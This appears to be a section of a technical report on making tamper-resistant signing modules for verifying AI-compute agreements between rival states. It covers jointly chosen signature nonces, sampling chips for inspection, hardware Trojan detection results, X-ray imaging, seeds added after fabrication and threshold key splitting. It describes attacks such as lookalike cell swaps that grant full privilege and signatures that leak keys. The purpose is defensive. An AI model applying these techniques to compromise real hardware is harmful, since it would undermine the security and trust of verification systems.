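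The parties can also keep ECDSA and choose k together with the chip. Poelstra (2023) describes a protocol for wallets, in which the host is the computer that asks for the signature:

1. The host picks a random number ρ and sends the chip a commitment to it, such as a hash, which fixes ρ without revealing it.
2. The chip computes k from the commitment, its private key and the message, and sends back R = kG.
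3. The host reveals ρ, and the chip checks it against the commitment.
4. Both compute t, a hash of R and ρ. The chip signs with k + t instead of k.
5. The host checks that the signature uses the point R + tG.

The chip has to fix R before it knows ρ, so it cannot steer k + t towards a value that suits the fab. The commitment protects the chip from a dishonest host, which could otherwise ask it to sign the same message twice and send a different ρ each time. The chip would then use the same k with two known values of t, giving the host two equations that it could solve for the two unknowns, k and the private key d.

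| Signature | What a dishonest chip can choose | Can outsiders check this without the private key? |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with random k | k, about 256 bits | No |
| Deterministic ECDSA or Ed25519 | k, if it ignores the rule | No |
| ECDSA with a jointly chosen k | Only whether to answer | Yes, if they supplied ρ |
| BLS, or RSA without random padding | Only whether to answer | Yes |

Poelstra's protocol gives no protection if the host is working with whoever altered the chip. If two rival states each supplied a ρ, and the chip added both values of t to k, an honest random number from either state would be enough to close the channel. Bitcoin developers published draft standards for this kind of signing in 2026, which a module's designers could adapt.

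A dishonest chip could still send about one bit at a time by deliberately failing to sign for certain results. The parties should log every failure and replace any module that fails more often than expected for its hardware.

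## Inspecting chips, mixing secrets and splitting the key

A module with a fake PUF or a leaking signature circuit can pass nearly every test outsiders run on it. Rival states can still defend themselves by opening some of the chips to look for changes, adding their own secrets to the key after fabrication, or dividing the key among chips from different fabs.

### How many chips to open

The usual way to see the smallest features of a chip destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If the fab has altered a share p of the chips and the inspectors pick n at random, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is

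1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the fab has altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including an altered one. When the altered share p is small, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3/p chips.

| Share of chips altered | Samples needed for 95% | Chance that 299 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 0.3% |

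These figures are for very large batches. In a batch of 1,000 modules with ten altered ones, 258 samples are enough. If only one module is altered, inspectors have to destroy 950 of the 1,000 for the same confidence.

To hide a large training run, a state has to falsify reports from many modules, and a modest sample would probably include at least one of them. But it may need only one altered module to make a rival look like a violator.

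A change to a photomask appears on every chip printed with that mask, so a single sample can reveal it. To alter only a few chips, the fab needs a second set of masks, or somebody has to swap chips later. The states should therefore choose the samples after the fab hands over the chips. Each state can publish a hash of a random number and then reveal the number, and the states can use a hash of both numbers to pick which modules go to the laboratory. They should enrol all the modules before this draw, so that anyone who later swaps one of the remaining modules needs a substitute with the same private key.

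### What the images reveal

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this assumption on four real chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm generations. One team made ten changes to each chip's design file so that it no longer matched the chip. In six places, the chip had a different logic cell (a small standard circuit, such as an AND gate) from the one in the file. In the other four, it had a logic cell where the file showed only filler. The 40 changes were spread among 3.4 million cells.

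To find the changes, the other team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, exposing the lowest layer, which shows the layout of the cells. It photographed this layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare each cell with a reference image of the same cell type. The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. The three it missed were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip.

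Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images with a new method. It looks only at the positions of the vias, the vertical connections between a cell and the wiring above it. The software combines 50 copies of each type of cell to get a clean pattern. It raises an alarm if a cell fits another type's pattern better than the pattern of the type in the file. These are the results for the six replaced cells on each chip:

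| Chip | Total cells | Imaging time | Found, original method | False alarms | Found, new method | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 6 | 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

People can check a few hundred false alarms by hand. On the 65 nm chip, the new method misclassified bright specks in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

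The changes in this test were at random places, but a real attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28 nm library that do different things but have identical via patterns. In four of them, one cell passes a bit on unchanged and the other inverts it. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each have one such pair. The 65 nm library has none, but the new method still missed about half the swaps in two of that library's ten most similar pairs.

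Sharper images of the same layer would not solve this, because the patterns are the same. Inspectors could tell some of the pairs apart using images that show the doping, but these are expensive to make for a whole chip. Opening more samples does not help if the inspectors cannot recognise the change.

Dorschel and colleagues tested what such a swap could do by altering the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat all software as fully privileged, with no change to the wiring. They did not manufacture the altered processors, but they note that such a change would let ordinary programs read secret keys from protected memory. This would expose a verification module's private key if it were stored there.

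The designer can remedy this by avoiding any cell that has a lookalike. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%. The fab still has those cells in its library, but the design no longer contains any lookalikes for them to replace.

Dorschel and colleagues consider only swaps between existing cells. They write that no practical defence is possible against an attacker without this limit, who could also change the doping. That is too pessimistic for a signing key, because some defences work even if nobody detects the change.

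Inspectors also need a layout they can trust. Both imaging studies assume that the finished design is clean, but people normally review a chip's source code, which software then turns into a layout. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against the source code as an open research problem. Each state could at least generate the layout from the source with its own tools and compare it with the file sent to the fab.

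Imaging time favours a small, separate module. The 28 nm test chip had an area of just under one square millimetre. At the same rate, an AI accelerator of about 800 square millimetres would take one microscope more than three years to image. Imaging 299 modules the size of the test chip would take ten microscopes about six weeks. Petrie and Aarne point out that building the guarantee processor deeply into an accelerator might make the processor harder to disable but would also make it harder for outsiders to audit.

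### X-rays

If inspectors could examine a chip without destroying it, they could check every module instead of a sample. X-ray imaging comes closest to making this possible. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) describes a method with a record resolution of 4 nm. Its developers want to use the method to check that nobody has altered a chip, but it needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays.

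A resolution of 4 nm is fine enough to show the vias of a 28 nm chip. It probably wouldn't reveal a dopant Trojan, because dopants are a tiny fraction of the atoms in a transistor. Speed is the bigger obstacle. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) say in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that X-ray methods can image intact chips but are still too slow for large-scale inspection. They are working on faster scans that exploit the regular structure of chips.

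Laboratory machines are easier to access but less precise. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, scanned a region of about 25 by 10 micrometres on a 130 nm chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm (*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, 2026). The scan took just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours for the same region with their previous detector. They think two hours would have been enough for similar quality. At ten hours per region, a square millimetre would take roughly three to five years, and at two hours, most of a year.

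Fonseca and colleagues also thinned the chip until six layers of circuitry remained and coated its back with platinum, so the sample was far from an intact module. *BeST* (2026) reports a synchrotron scan of part of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller, which the researchers also thinned from the back. NIST expects inspectors to X-ray representative samples, not every chip.

AI may speed up some of this work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports that an AI agent at Argonne National Laboratory found the boundary between two regions of a chip by using live X-ray images to decide where to scan next. This saves time when researchers know what they are looking for, but an inspector looking for an unknown Trojan still has to scan everything.

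X-rays can also damage a chip, which is why Aidukas and colleagues want to reduce the dose. Even slight damage could shift the transistor thresholds in a PUF and change its reading. The states should therefore scan a module before enrolment, or test whether its key survives the scan.

### Why a PUF is awkward to inspect

Inspectors can check a PUF's layout to confirm that it consists of real SRAM cells, that its output goes to the key generator and nowhere else, and that no hidden cipher replaces that output. They cannot check the cells' startup values as they can check the contents of a boot ROM, because the design doesn't specify which cells should start as 0 and which as 1.

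A biased cell can also look normal. If a fab makes one gate 1% longer, an inspector measuring a single chip cannot tell the change from ordinary variation, which is about 4% in Masoumian and colleagues' simulations. Comparing the start-up values of many chips is a better way to find such offsets.

Inspectors also learn little about other chips' readings by opening a PUF. Even if they find a genuine PUF in all 299 samples, the fab could still have copied the readings of the remaining modules during testing. Inspectors can only check whether the chips have a path that would allow such copying.

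Rührmair and van Dijk called in 2013 for "certifiable" PUFs, which would let the holder verify that the maker built the PUF faithfully and that nobody has manipulated it since. The check would have to work offline, because if people had to ask a trusted authority every time they used the PUF, the authority could provide the same security more simply without a PUF.

At the time, Rührmair and van Dijk knew of no PUF or protocol that met these conditions. The imaging methods available in 2026 do not make an ordinary PUF certifiable either. Electron microscopy destroys the PUF it checks, and X-ray imaging is too slow to check every module and cannot show whether somebody has already copied the reading. Bellemare lists "proof of fabrication", a way to verify that a physical chip matches its open design, among the unsolved challenges.

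### Adding secrets after manufacture

The states can make a predictable PUF harmless by adding secrets after the chip leaves the fab. In the simplest version, states A and B each load a random 256-bit number, called a seed, into the chip. The chip hashes both seeds together with its PUF key and uses the result as its private key. Even if A's fab knows the PUF key and shares it with A, they still have to guess B's seed from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

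Seeds from outside protect a chip however the fab learned its PUF key. The fab may have built a pattern into the memory, kept a twin chip, replaced the PUF with a cipher or copied the reading on the test line. The seeds also protect a chip whose TRNG has only a few billion possible outputs.

But the states cannot tell whether the chip really used their seeds. A dishonest chip could ignore them and derive its private key from the PUF alone, and the public key would look just as random. Elliptic-curve arithmetic allows a version that outsiders can check:

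1. The chip derives a private number d₀ from its PUF and publishes Q₀ = d₀G.
2. State A picks a secret number a, and state B picks b. Each publishes a hash of its point, aG or bG.
3. Once both hashes are public, the states reveal the points and load a and b into the chip.
4. The chip's private key becomes d₀ + a + b. Its public key must then be Q₀ + aG + bG, which anyone can calculate.

For example, if d₀ is 5, a is 7 and b is 9, the private key is 21 and the public key is 5G + 7G + 9G = 21G. If the chip signs with a different key, its signatures fail the check.

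Without the hashes in step 2, A could wait until it knew Q₀ and bG, pick a number z, and publish zG − Q₀ − bG as its own point. The three points would then add up to zG, so A would know the private key, z, and a chip from A's fab could sign with it.

The chip has to keep the seeds while its power is off, but a laboratory can read them if they are stored in antifuses. If state A made the module and also hosts it, A might know the PUF key from its fab and read B's seed from the antifuses. Encrypting the seed with the PUF key wouldn't help, because A would know that key too. Battery-backed memory that a tamper alarm erases would be safer. If the PUF is genuine, the seeds alone are not enough to compute the private key.

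Caliptra already uses the basic idea. It is an open-source security block for data-centre chips, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Each chip derives its first identity key from a secret set during manufacture. The owner can later program another secret, called field entropy, into the chip's fuses. Caliptra combines the two secrets to derive another identity key, which someone who copied only the manufacturing secret in the supply chain cannot compute.

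Field entropy is meant for the device's owner, but two rival states would each have to contribute a seed and record the new public key when they program the seeds. In Caliptra, the first identity key signs a certificate for the later one, so someone who knows the manufacturing secret could sign a certificate for a false key. A state that relied on the certificate alone would accept the false key.

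Adding seeds doesn't stop a hidden circuit in the chip from leaking the private key. The circuit can read both seeds as they enter, or read the final key once the chip computes it, and then leak the key through the random numbers in the chip's signatures. Signature schemes that don't let the chip choose any part of the signature close most of that channel, but a host working with the fab could still recover the key from the chip's power consumption or radio emissions.

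### Dividing the key among several chips

The states can leave their secrets in separate chips and have the chips sign jointly, instead of loading every secret into one chip. No chip then has the whole key, so a hidden circuit in one of them cannot leak it.

Suppose a module contains three chips from different fabs, with private numbers d₁, d₂ and d₃. They publish d₁G, d₂G and d₃G, and the module's public key is the sum of these points. The matching private key is d = d₁ + d₂ + d₃, but no chip ever calculates it.

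BLS signatures make joint signing simple. Each chip computes the same point M from the message and multiplies it by its own number. Adding the results gives

d₁M + d₂M + d₃M = dM

This is the ordinary BLS signature for the private key d, and outsiders check it against the module's public key. A fab that knows d₁ still cannot sign, because it lacks the other two numbers. As with the seeds, each chip has to publish a hash of its point before it sees the other points, or the last chip could choose a point that cancels the others.

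*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a system of this kind built from more than a hundred commercial security processors of the sort found in smart cards. Groups of processors jointly generate keys, decrypt messages and sign. A group keeps its key secret as long as at least one member is honest, so a group of three tolerates two that leak all their secrets. The joint procedure added less than 1% to the computation for signing and decryption, so speed is no obstacle for a module that sends a report every hour.

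Myst protects the key well, but if every chip in a group has to take part, any one of them can block a signature. A state could use this to stop a module from signing at an inconvenient moment and blame a fault. Threshold signing solves the problem by letting any k of n chips sign.

The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. To let any two of three chips sign, the method makes the secret the starting value of a straight line and gives each chip the value at a different later step. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 4 at each step, the three shares are 11, 15 and 19. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime. One share reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can start anywhere. Two shares fix the line, so the secret can be calculated from the first two as 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. In threshold signing, the same weights (here 2 and −1) combine the chips'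 partial signatures, so nobody has to reconstruct the secret.

No single machine should hand out the shares, because it would have the whole key. Instead, each chip can generate its own secret number and send shares of it to the other chips. Each chip then adds up the shares it has received, and the private key is the sum of all the secret numbers.

As with the tables of public keys, the threshold involves a trade-off. This table also shows how often a module would fail if each chip independently had a 1% chance of breaking down in a year:

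| Arrangement | Chips needed to steal the key | Chips needed to block signing | Module failures in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.001% |

Later work has made threshold signing more practical. In 2020, Komlo and Goldberg published FROST, a method that needs only two rounds of messages, and the Internet Research Task Force issued a specification for it in 2024. One version produces signatures that pass an ordinary Ed25519 check. If a chip sends a false contribution, the signing attempt fails, but the other chips can identify which one sent it. In 2022, Ruffing and colleagues added ROAST, which keeps starting new attempts until enough honest chips have finished one.

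### Shared suppliers and false reports

Splitting a key helps only if no single attacker controls enough of the chips to reconstruct it. If each of three chips independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1%. But if they share a supplier that has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the risk is at least 5%.

Chips from different fabs may still contain the same licensed processor core or random number generator, come from the same design software, or pass through the same packaging plant. Synopsys licenses its SRAM PUF to chip makers, so two unrelated companies could easily be using the same key generator. If the chips run the same firmware, one malicious update could extract every share of the key. The states should trace each chip's suppliers, give each chip separate firmware, and require both sides to approve every update.

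The state hosting a module may also try to extract the key. Suppose a module in state A contains one chip from A's fab and one from B's, and both must sign. A may already know the share in its own chip, in which case it needs to extract only the share in B's. Splitting the key therefore protects B from A's fab, but B's chip must still resist attempts to extract its share in A's laboratory.

The chips must also check what they sign. If one chip measures the AI hardware and the others sign whatever it sends them, a compromised measuring chip can get false reports signed without knowing the other chips' key shares. Each chip needs to receive the data directly, or at least enough of it to detect a false report. This complicates the module because the data wires must reach several chips, and no chip can be allowed to alter the data the others receive.

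### Which defence stops which attack

The last column assumes that the attacker controls only one of the chips that share the key.

| Attack | Inspecting samples | Adding seeds | Splitting the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fab replaces the PUF with a cipher | Finds the extra circuit if a sample contains it | Stops it | The fab learns one share |
| The fab copies PUF readings during testing | Can find the path but not the copying | Stops it | The fab learns one share |
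| The fab bakes a pattern into the PUF | Sees nothing, because the layout is unchanged | Stops it | The fab learns one share |
| Altered doping makes the TRNG predictable | Needs images that show doping | Stops it | The fab learns one share |
| A hidden circuit leaks the key through signatures | Finds it if the change is visible and in the sample | Does not stop it | The circuit can leak only one share |
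| Somebody alters one chip in 100,000 | Almost always misses it | Helps only if the change makes the key predictable | One share is exposed |
| The host extracts keys in a laboratory | Does not help | Does not help while the chip is running | The host must extract more shares |
| A chip signs false measurements | May find the altered circuit | Does not help | Works if the other chips check the data |
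| A chip refuses to sign | May find the cause | Does not help | Works if there are enough spare chips |
| An endorser vouches for a software imitation | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help; both states must list the key |
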